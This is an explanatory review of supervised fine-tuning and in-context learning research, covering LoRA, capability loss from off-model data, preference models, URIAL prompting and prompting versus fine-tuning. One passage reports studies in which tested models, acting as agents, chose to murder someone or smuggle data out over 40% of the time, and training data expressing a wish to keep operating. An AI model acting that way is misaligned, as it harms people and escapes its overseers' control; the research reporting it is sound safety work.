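OpenAI trained the supervised version of InstructGPT for 16 epochs. It used a learning rate of about 0.00001 for the two smaller models and half that for the largest, which has 175 billion weights, and lowered the rate gradually during training. The loss on demonstrations held back from training was lowest after one epoch and then rose. This is the standard sign of overfitting, when a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. But the answers kept improving with more epochs, as measured by both human ratings and the reward model's scores, so OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep.

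The two measures can disagree because the loss depends on the exact words of the held-out response. After many epochs, a model may put nearly all its probability on one good way to begin an answer. If the contractor began the held-out response another way, the loss is high, even though a reader would be satisfied with either beginning. A low loss on new demonstrations is therefore an unreliable sign of a good assistant.

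Fine-tuning for one purpose often weakens a model's other abilities, and the learning rate affects how much. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate prevented much of this damage while teaching specialised tasks about as well. They also compared several other remedies. A new method, which reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, best balanced specialised performance against general abilities, but none of the remedies removed the trade-off entirely.

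### Changing all the weights or a few

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper alternative. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold about 524,000 numbers, or about 3% as many. LoRA restricts the kind of change training can make, and it usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning in one set of experiments on a model with 32 billion weights.

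A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and fine-tuning changes some layers more than others. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion weights with their fine-tuned versions. In the largest, OLMo 2 32B, the two versions' internal representations were nearly identical up to layer 56, with a similarity above 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Similarity then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most near the final layer.

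The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the middle layers of a 7-billion-weight model, the model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 28% with LoRA on all layers. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers gave worse results. They suggest that new information overwrites old features in the top layers but combines with existing knowledge in the middle ones. Their test used mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the middle layers are also the best ones to train for politeness or refusal.

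### Training on another model's words can cost ability

Off-model data are demonstrations that the model being trained did not write. De la Fuente and Conmy tested how training on such data affects performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They first had GPT-4.1 write answers that showed concern for animals or a wish to keep operating. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, a small Qwen model, then rewrote the answers to make the reasons more explicit, and they trained the student on the rewritten answers.

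The student scored about 0.73 before training. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 0.67 in the animal-welfare experiment and 0.69 in the self-preservation one. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, it scored between 0.57 and 0.60. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered the score as little as the student's own did, so the strength of the teacher does not explain the difference. But the off-model rewrites taught the intended behaviour more strongly, so a developer who avoids them may lose some of that effect.

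A larger experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,963 responses by Claude Opus, written from a philosophy of impermanence that was meant to make the model less self-interested. In tests where the model acted as an agent and could choose to murder someone or smuggle data out, the average rate at which it did so fell from above 40% to under 3%. But its GPQA score also fell, from about 0.70 to 0.48.

De la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of this loss with replay. Before training, they had Qwen3-32B answer 2,956 ordinary prompts, then mixed these answers into the training data from the start, making up about 23% of it. The GPQA score returned to 0.687, and the rate of harmful choices stayed low, at 4%. Adding replay only after the main training also restored the score, but it weakened the taught behaviour. When Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts instead, the score stayed at 0.39, so the benefit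 came from training on Qwen's own answers, not from the variety of the prompts.

The model lost some points because it did not always reach a final answer. After full fine-tuning on the Claude responses alone, it reached one on about 71% of attempts, compared with 98% before training and 96% with replay. A longer limit would not have helped, because when the model did answer, it answered quickly. It was also less accurate on the questions it finished than it had been before training.

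*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* (2026) attributes the damage to a change in reasoning style. The models had learned to solve problems in their own style, and training on another model's answers moved them into one they used badly. This fits the results well. Scores on a multiple-choice test with one-token answers barely moved, while some models became much worse at long mathematics problems. Further training on a small amount of a model's own writing about unrelated subjects usually restored most of the lost ability, which suggests that the ability had survived. The same pattern mostly held for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so LoRA neither causes the damage nor reliably prevents it.

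The two sets of experiments partly disagree. De la Fuente and Conmy found no clear extra damage from off-model data on a general mathematics test. They also found that off-model data did more damage when the student gave the teacher's text a lower probability. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports only a weak link of that kind. In its experiments, training on lists of numbers from another model did little harm, even though the numbers were harder for the student to predict than ordinary answers.

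Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a more general explanation in *RL's Razor*. They found that how much a model forgets depends on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. SFT moves the model towards the demonstrations, however far they are from its original behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to find a solution close to the original model, and so preserves more of its earlier abilities.

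These results matter most for developers who further fine-tune a finished assistant. The Qwen models had already been trained to reason at length. A model fresh from pretraining has less of a settled reasoning style to lose, so fine-tuning may damage it less, but these experiments did not test that.

### What the loss leaves out

The SFT loss is computed only on tokens that a demonstrator wrote. Training lowers the probability of the alternatives only because probabilities must add up to 1, and how much it lowers each one depends on how likely it already was, regardless of how bad it is. If the demonstration is a careful answer about medication, the loss doesn't distinguish a slightly wordy alternative from a dangerous one.

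A reward model, or preference model, does learn which response is worse, because developers train its scores, r, on pairs of better and worse responses with the loss

L = log(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the better response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so training now adjusts the weights according to which response is worse.

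Askell and colleagues compared this method with imitation in models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. They trained one version to imitate the good response in each pair and another to score the good response above the bad one. They then tested how well each picked out good responses, using the average log-probability per token as the imitation model's score.

Preference modelling did much better than imitation learning on tasks where quality is a matter of degree (judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story, and deciding which of two situations is more pleasant), and its lead often grew with model size. There was little difference on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. An imitation model can learn from graded data only by copying the few best examples, which wastes the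 rest, or by copying mediocre ones as well. It avoids both problems when answers are either right or wrong, because it can copy every correct example.

The comparison measured how well models recognise good answers, not how well they write them, and the imitation models had an advantage on the programming task because they had already seen a lot of similar code. Even so, it suggests that demonstrations are likely to be enough when the choice is close to right or wrong, as with declining to help with a bomb, where a set of good refusals covers most of what the model needs to learn. They are less likely to be enough when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much to tell a worried parent about a drug overdose, because one good answer gives the model little information about which other answers would be nearly as good and which would put a child at risk.

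## How do demonstrations in the prompt steer a base model?

Demonstrations in a prompt are only text for the model to continue. They help because they narrow down what kind of text the model is continuing.

### Examples as evidence

The same question leads to different next lines in a quiz sheet, a forum and a help page, so a model that predicts well has to pick up from the opening lines which kind of source it is continuing. If s stands for the kind of source, the model's prediction behaves like a weighted average over sources:

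p(answer | D, q) = Σ p(s | D, q) × p(answer | s, D, q)

Adding demonstrations to the prompt shifts the base model's probability towards the sources that would have produced them.

Suppose that, before any examples, there is a 1% chance that the text comes from an assistant-like source, one that answers each question courteously. Suppose also that this source is five times as likely as the others to produce each demonstration. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration then multiplies the odds that the text comes from the assistant-like source by five.

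| Examples | Odds for an assistant-like source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 99 | 97% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few examples can have a large effect. The model already has some ability to write such answers, and the examples only have to identify the kind of text. The benefit levels off as the probability approaches 100%, so a sixth example can add at most three percentage points. If the starting probability were zero, no number of examples would raise it.

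*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) works this idea out mathematically. Its example is a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish". Biographies in the pretraining data often go from a name to a nationality, and the prompt points to that pattern.

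The prompt is still odd, because a biography would go on to an occupation, not another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the underlying pattern than the unnatural joins between examples take away. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining data exactly and that the data came from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes. Models trained on small artificial datasets of this kind learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden patterns in the pretraining data were crucial to this ability.

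### Later examples count for less

In the invented case, every example is equally strong evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied how evidence adds up in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two other chat models of similar size. They chose personas that these models normally reject, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Each example was a question about whether a statement is something the model would say, followed by the persona's answer. They put up to 128 examples in the prompt and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character.

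This probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as in the table. But later examples added less than earlier ones, and a modified formula fitted better:

log odds after N examples = log of the starting odds + γ × N^(1−α)

γ is the strength of the first example, and α sets how fast later ones weaken. With α = 0, the formula reduces to the simple case above. With α = ½, the assistant-like source would need nine examples to reach 56% and 25 to reach 97%. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour on data not used to fit the formula. Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the starting odds directly, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. This changed how many examples the model needed to reach the same probability, as the formula predicts.

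These were chat models, so their starting odds reflected assistant training as well as pretraining. The formula also describes only average behaviour in a choice between two alternatives. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the same process inside a model. It measures how strongly the model's internal state points towards each of several personas as the model reads more statements from one of them. In a Llama model, that persona stood out most at the sixth layer.

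The Bayesian account has gaps. In the simple version, the order of the examples makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Real models are sensitive to order, and so were the small models that Xie and colleagues trained. Models can also fail to use what is in the prompt. *BED-LLM* (2025), which studies how a model can gather information by asking questions, reports that the model's conclusions often contradicted answers it had already received. A list of similar examples is also an easy case, because they all support the same conclusion. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the account to stories, where a later event can reverse what an earlier one suggested. A long conversation may be more like a story in this respect, because the user's messages are also evidence.

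### Attention as a step of gradient descent

A second account concerns how the network could learn from examples without changing its weights. Language models are transformers, networks that use a component called attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Attention scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, then adds up their information in proportion to those scores.

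von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this sum can equal a training step. Take a model that predicts y = Wx and starts with W = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over N examples gives

W = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

For a new input x, the updated model predicts

Wx = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

A simplified attention layer computes the right-hand side. It multiplies each example's answer by how well that example's input matches the new one, then adds up the results. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent sets W to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6. Attention computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6, without storing W.

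Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers with this kind of attention on such problems, and the learned weights matched the construction or behaved very much like it. They expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made a broader claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, where they described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning and reported that it behaves similarly to ordinary fine-tuning on real language tasks.

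Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disputed the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. They pointed out that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically to learn from lists of examples, whereas language models acquire the ability from ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the proposed construction would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some attention matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. Finally, the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not gradient descent on the whole set. Shen and colleagues confirmed the effect on in-context learning by giving LLaMA 7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

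Both accounts can be right, because the Bayesian one describes the model's predictions and the gradient one describes a way to compute them. The two can coincide for linear regression, where a standard method called ridge regression gives the Bayesian estimate under common assumptions. *Context Collapse* (2026), in its review of the field, reports that transformers trained on regression can imitate both ridge regression and gradient descent. But answering an open question courteously is very different from solving a regression problem. For assistant prompts, the Bayesian account is more useful because it predicts which examples should help.

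### Fourteen conversations without a refusal

It predicts that examples can bring out behaviour they do not contain. If the examples identify an assistant-like source, the model should also show other habits of such sources. The long prompt that Askell and colleagues used in 2021 gives some evidence for this. Two of the researchers wrote its 14 conversations without any special design, before building their tests. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never has to refuse a dangerous request or resist manipulation.

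The researchers then wrote about 200 test items, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and the rest for other qualities. Each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. They judged which answer the model favoured by how much the question raised each answer's probability, so that a long answer would not score lower merely for its length. The prompt improved the results, and larger models tended to do better with it. This was also true of the harmlessness items, although the prompt contained no refusals. Askell and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at recognising what a prompt implies.

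The effect of model size was clearest for toxicity. The researchers had models continue 1,000 text openings, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but with it, toxicity appeared to fall as models grew. For the toxic openings, the reduction became large only at about 13 billion weights. Automatic detectors have known biases. The paper also notes that methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity can reduce it much further.

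The prompt made smaller models worse at two sets of programming problems but helped those with 13 and 52 billion weights. It also slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

Hired raters also compared pairs of models in about 6,000 exchanges, choosing the more helpful and honest response. Ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion weights, then barely changed, possibly because the raters worked too quickly to notice finer differences. A prompt with one conversation did worse than the full prompt of 14. The raters did not evaluate a model without a prompt, because it probably would not have kept to the dialogue format. The evidence that prompting helps therefore comes from the automatic tests and the researchers' own items.

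Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce a fully aligned assistant. One worry was that a model might imitate an honest person without being honest about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight.

### URIAL's three restyled examples

Lin and colleagues got strong results with a much shorter prompt, which they named URIAL. It contains the renewable-energy question, a question about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the refusal to suggest ways of torturing a friend. They rewrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a numbered list where it suits the question, and a short summary. They chose this approach after finding that base models and finished assistants differ mainly in stylistic words. The refusal comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to deal with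 the friend's theft.

They tested it on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary ones from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and depth. ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to the other 200, which were harmful requests or attempts to provoke bad behaviour. People who compared pairs of answers agreed with the automatic judgements 87.8% of the time.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six |
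|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, official chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, official chat version | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
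| Llama 2 70B, official chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, URIAL beat the official assistants on average. Its largest gains over a bare base model were in safety. The prompt mattered more for safety than the size of the base model, since without examples the 70-billion-weight model was no safer than the small one.

More examples did not always help. Going from three examples to eight raised the safety score of Llama 2 7B from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered all its other scores. With only the renewable-energy example, Llama 2 70B still averaged 4.62. A different set of three examples gave Mistral almost the same average as the original set. Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL for everything and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

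URIAL adds several things to plain examples at once, including a system prompt, a refusal and a new style. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, separated some of their effects by removing the headings, the system prompt and the examples in every combination. They used 200 of the same instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The examples mattered most. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.28 with the examples alone, while the 70-billion-weight model averaged 3.81 with the headings and system prompt but no examples. When the examples were included, the headings and system prompt made little difference to the average.

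The system prompt affected safety in the smaller models. Adding it to the examples raised the 7-billion-weight model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00, while helpfulness fell from 4.36 to 4.25. The largest model showed no such trade-off.

### The gap to official assistants

URIAL's success depended partly on which assistants it was compared with. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, an established benchmark in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10.

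| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Official assistant, first answer | Official assistant, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Averaged over both answers, the GPT-4 base model with URIAL scored 6.50, against 8.99 for the finished GPT-4 of March 2023. On first answers, URIAL beat the official assistant only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both used in Lin and colleagues' original tests. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-answer score with URIAL hardly rose, while the official assistant's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Most of the new gap therefore came from better post-training, which included far more data than three examples and often RLHF. When Zhao and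 colleagues used the same small set of examples for prompting and fine-tuning, the first-answer scores were much closer.

URIAL did much worse on follow-up questions, probably because each of its examples contains a single question and answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples with a second question and answer, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three longer conversations to the original examples, under their own heading, raised it to 6.71, still a point below the official assistant. Extending the original examples barely helped Mistral 7B v0.2, but adding the three conversations raised its score from 5.55 to 6.31. Adding six conversations worked no better than adding three.

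### How much the decoding settings contribute

Some of URIAL's apparent effect came from how the software chose each token. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which means always taking the most probable token, and penalized tokens that had already appeared. With these settings but no examples, base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers in MT-Bench. Adding URIAL's examples raised this only to 7.00. The official assistant did well under nearly any settings, so fine-tuning had made good answers less dependent on them.

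This seems to conflict with the large effect of examples on Llama 2. The tests and judges differed, and the base models may also have differed in how much assistant-like text they were pretrained on. A model trained on more of it is more likely to answer well without examples, which leaves less for examples to add. MT-Bench also does not test harmful requests, where URIAL made the most difference.

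Base models from 2025 and 2026 whose midtraining data included instructions and responses may need examples even less for ordinary questions. The URIAL measurements described here come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

### Which parts of an example matter

Earlier research on classification found that examples with random labels work nearly as well as examples with correct labels. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this holds for open-ended questions by changing URIAL's three examples and scoring the first answers on MT-Bench.

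| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Right answers, each under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Showing only the answers worked almost as well as showing complete examples. Showing only the questions made the results worse, presumably because a list of questions is likely to continue with another question. Giving the wrong kind of answer, such as a poem in response to a coding question, was worse than giving no example.

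The Bayesian account explains this pattern well. Mismatched pairs are evidence of a document in which answers are unrelated to questions, and a model that continues such a document should answer badly. More mismatched pairs should make its answers worse. That happened in some cases. When the number of mismatched pairs rose from three to six, Llama's score fell from 5.69 to 2.13. But Mistral's rose from 5.04 to 5.59, so the account does not predict every result.

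Adding more good examples soon stops helping. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral up to 50 demonstrations and Llama more than 200, drawn from SkillMix, a carefully made dataset. First-answer scores improved up to between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. Llama's scores declined slightly beyond 100. Other researchers have found that performance in translation and summarisation keeps improving with many examples. A plausible reason is that each translated sentence adds information about the languages, while additional polite answers mostly repeat what the first few showed about the style.

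One well-chosen example improved Llama's MT-Bench score as much as many random ones. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score. It raised Llama's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, matching the best result from adding random examples. Some of this gain may be specific to MT-Bench, since they used it to choose the example. On AlpacaEval, another set of instructions, the same example raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

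### Examples picked for each question

A developer can also choose new examples for each question. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) started with 9,716 prompts that people had written for an open dataset, each paired with an answer from ChatGPT. For each test question, a search program found the most similar prompts and placed about nine of them and their answers before the question, with the most similar last.

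GPT-4 preferred base Llama 2 13B's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 11.4% of the time when Llama's prompt contained no examples, and 78.4% of the time when it contained the retrieved examples. The official chat version of Llama scored 84.1%. Random examples from the same collection raised the base model's score to 62.9%, so most of the improvement came from having any examples at all, and a smaller part came from their relevance.

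Retrieving examples for each question is slower than using a fixed prompt, because the software can process a fixed prompt once and store the result but has to process retrieved examples afresh each time. Retrieved examples also did less well than URIAL when Lin and colleagues tried them with Llama 2 7B. They averaged 3.72 against URIAL's 4.33, and scored only 2.17 on safety.

Han's results show how retrieved examples can lead a model to refuse inconsistently. When a user asked for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, the model sometimes declined and sometimes insulted the user. The two most similar prompts in the collection asked for a dirty joke and for help putting a curse on someone, and ChatGPT had refused both. The next three were harmless requests with ordinary answers. Han suspects that this mixture caused the inconsistency. We would also expect inconsistency from a model that conditions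 on its prompt, since the examples supported both refusing and complying.

### The first ten tokens

Demonstrations have most of their effect at the start of an answer. *Take Off the Training Wheels!* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base Llama 2 7B's predictions with and without demonstrations at each token of 100 responses. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens and became similar later.

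Liu and colleagues then let models write ten tokens with the demonstrations in the prompt, removed the demonstrations, and had the models finish alone. In comparisons with GPT-4's answers, Mistral 7B won 39.7% of the time, against 40.4% when the demonstrations stayed in the prompt throughout. Removing them made generation nearly five times faster. However, Llama 2 7B lost some helpfulness and depth on Lin and colleagues' more detailed grading scheme. Liu and colleagues recovered much of this loss by saving part of the model's internal state from the first stage and reusing it in the second, which also raised Mistral's win rate to 44.3%.

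The Bayesian account suggests that the model needs the demonstrations less once an answer has begun in a courteous and relevant way, because that opening is itself evidence about what kind of text this is. Lists, such as a list of famous musicians, are an exception because each new item is a partly fresh start. Liu and colleagues found that the demonstrations affected the first tokens of every item. Their method often did poorly on such requests because it had dropped the demonstrations by the second or third item.

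## With the same examples, does prompting or fine-tuning work better?

With only a few dozen examples, prompting and fine-tuning do about equally well on single questions, though prompting does better with some base models. Fine-tuning works better with thousands of examples, and it does much better on follow-up questions. Prompting usually works better when the model has to reason about new facts in the examples.

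### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same base model, examples, decoding settings and test for both methods, so URIAL's scores against official assistants cannot show which method works better.

A fair comparison should also run each method at its best. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement among earlier studies to unequal conditions. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning compared models of different sizes or gave the two methods different numbers of examples. One study that favoured prompting fine-tuned for only one epoch, although the answers from OpenAI's fine-tuned models kept improving over many more.

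### From three examples to 4,000

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning for chat using the same examples. These came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 single-question conversations written with GPT-4-Turbo, each combining two randomly chosen skills. In one, a user planning computer classes for older people asks what to cover, and the answer gives a seven-part programme.

Zhao and colleagues compared prompts of various lengths with fine-tuning on between 3 and 4,000 examples. Their longest prompts nearly filled the models' context windows, with 50 examples for base Mistral 7B v0.2 and 250 for base Llama 3.1 8B. They tested both methods on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions, and repeated the runs with different random samples of examples because a lucky choice of three could otherwise decide the result.

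With up to 50 examples, prompting and fine-tuning Mistral led to almost identical scores on first answers. Beyond 50, only fine-tuning was possible, and its score kept rising until it came close to the official assistant's.

With Llama, prompting did better than fine-tuning with 3 to 30 examples. The best prompt had 20 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning matched or beat it only with 2,000 or 4,000. A developer with this base model and 30 good examples would therefore have done better to put them in the prompt.

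Prompting levelled off on a larger test too. AlpacaEval has 805 questions and measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's. These are the prompted base models' win rates:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Zhao and colleagues were surprised that fine-tuning on as few as three examples worked, since they expected the model to overfit. Their training settings may explain the result, because they left the model little opportunity to memorise the answers. With a batch size of two, six epochs on three examples take about a dozen updates, and the learning rate for Mistral was a fifth of the one OpenAI used for its smaller InstructGPT models.

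The training settings also changed with the amount of data. Training ran for six epochs in small batches on sets of up to 300 examples, and for 15 epochs in batches of 128 on sets of 1,000 or more. Some of the difference in results between small and large sets may therefore come from these settings.

Example quality mattered for both methods. When Zhao and colleagues replaced SkillMix with random examples from Evol-Instruct, a larger and less carefully made set, both did significantly worse. The drop for fine-tuning was smaller with Llama than with Mistral, so a better base model may partly make up for weaker examples.

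### The second question in a conversation

Fine-tuning had its clearest advantage on follow-up questions. As the number of examples grew, the fine-tuned models' scores rose, and the fine-tuned Mistral almost matched the official assistant. The prompted models' scores fell, eventually below those of the base models with no examples. Yet both methods used the same SkillMix conversations, none of which contains a follow-up.

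The Bayesian account of prompting suggests why prompted models handle follow-ups worse than fine-tuned ones. A prompt with 50 single-question conversations is strong evidence that every question in the document starts a new conversation. A follow-up such as "Now make it shorter" doesn't fit that pattern, and each extra example makes the mismatch worse. Fine-tuned models learned from the same conversations, but those conversations are no longer in the context when the follow-up arrives. The Bayesian account also fits the finding that two-turn examples in the prompt recover some of the lost performance.

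Zhao and colleagues also compared the next-token predictions of base Mistral with those of three altered versions, measuring the KL divergence at each token of 25 SkillMix answers. With URIAL in the prompt, the predictions differed from the base model's for the first few tokens and then became nearly the same. After fine-tuning, they differed throughout the answer. Fine-tuning on just three examples moved the predictions further from the base model's than URIAL did, and fine-tuning on 4,000 moved them further still. Fine-tuning therefore affects later parts of an answer, where the prompt has little effect, though a larger change isn't necessarily better.

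Combining fine-tuning and prompting did not help. The official Mistral assistant scored 7.92 on first answers and 7.18 on follow-ups without URIAL in its prompt, and 7.58 and 6.48 with it. With only URIAL's questions added, its first-answer score fell to 4.29 because it sometimes tried to answer all of them.

### What InstructGPT's labellers preferred

OpenAI made an earlier comparison on real customers' requests, though the prompted and fine-tuned models had much less equal data. Contractors judged outputs from plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 after SFT, and GPT-3 after both SFT and RLHF. To write the prompt, two researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates, and OpenAI used the one whose outputs scored highest with its reward model.

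In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors preferred prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3, the SFT model to both, and the RLHF model to all three. They preferred the largest RLHF model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. Both figures include the effect of preference training, so the 71% doesn't measure how much SFT improves on a prompt.

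The SFT model had learned from about 13,000 demonstrations, while the prompt held only a few. Its lead therefore shows what a company could gain by collecting more demonstrations, not which method makes better use of the same ones. But more data did not guarantee a lead. The models that OpenAI fine-tuned on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, which covered the wrong kind of task, did only about as well as prompted GPT-3.

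OpenAI checked two possible sources of bias. The contractors who judged the outputs had also written demonstrations, so they might have preferred models that reflected their taste. But a separate group who had produced no training data ranked the models similarly. The test requests also came from people using early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results changed little on requests written for GPT-3. However, OpenAI left the prompted version of GPT-3 out of that test because customers had designed those requests to work with GPT-3.

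### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

While the chat comparisons test whether a model learns a way of answering, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether a model can use new information. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model already trained as an assistant, made-up facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked it about things that followed from those facts.

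One test used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In training, her name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. Gemini was almost always right when all the facts were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, even though random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

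The SFT loss accounts for this failure, which researchers call the reversal curse. Training on the sentence raises

p(description | name; θ)

but nothing in it directly raises p(name | description; θ). The training set also included other celebrities whose names sometimes came last. The model had practised producing those names, so it chose them whatever the description was. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model learns the reverse direction only if training explicitly makes it predict the name. Even then, it seems to store the two directions as separate entries instead of forming a single representation of the fact. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can find the description there and read off the name beside it.

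Prompting also did better at deduction. In one set of problems, the model was given statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations are enough to solve some of these problems, but prompting did much better. Its advantage was smaller on a body of invented knowledge about 110 categories, written in nonsense words so that pretraining couldn't help. In that test, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts confused the model. Neither method did well when the model had to infer everything about a category from only the larger category it belonged to.

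A developer can close much of this gap before training. Lampinen and colleagues put the facts in a prompt, had a model write out reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the prompted one. With the added text, the model trains directly on conclusions it would otherwise have to draw itself.

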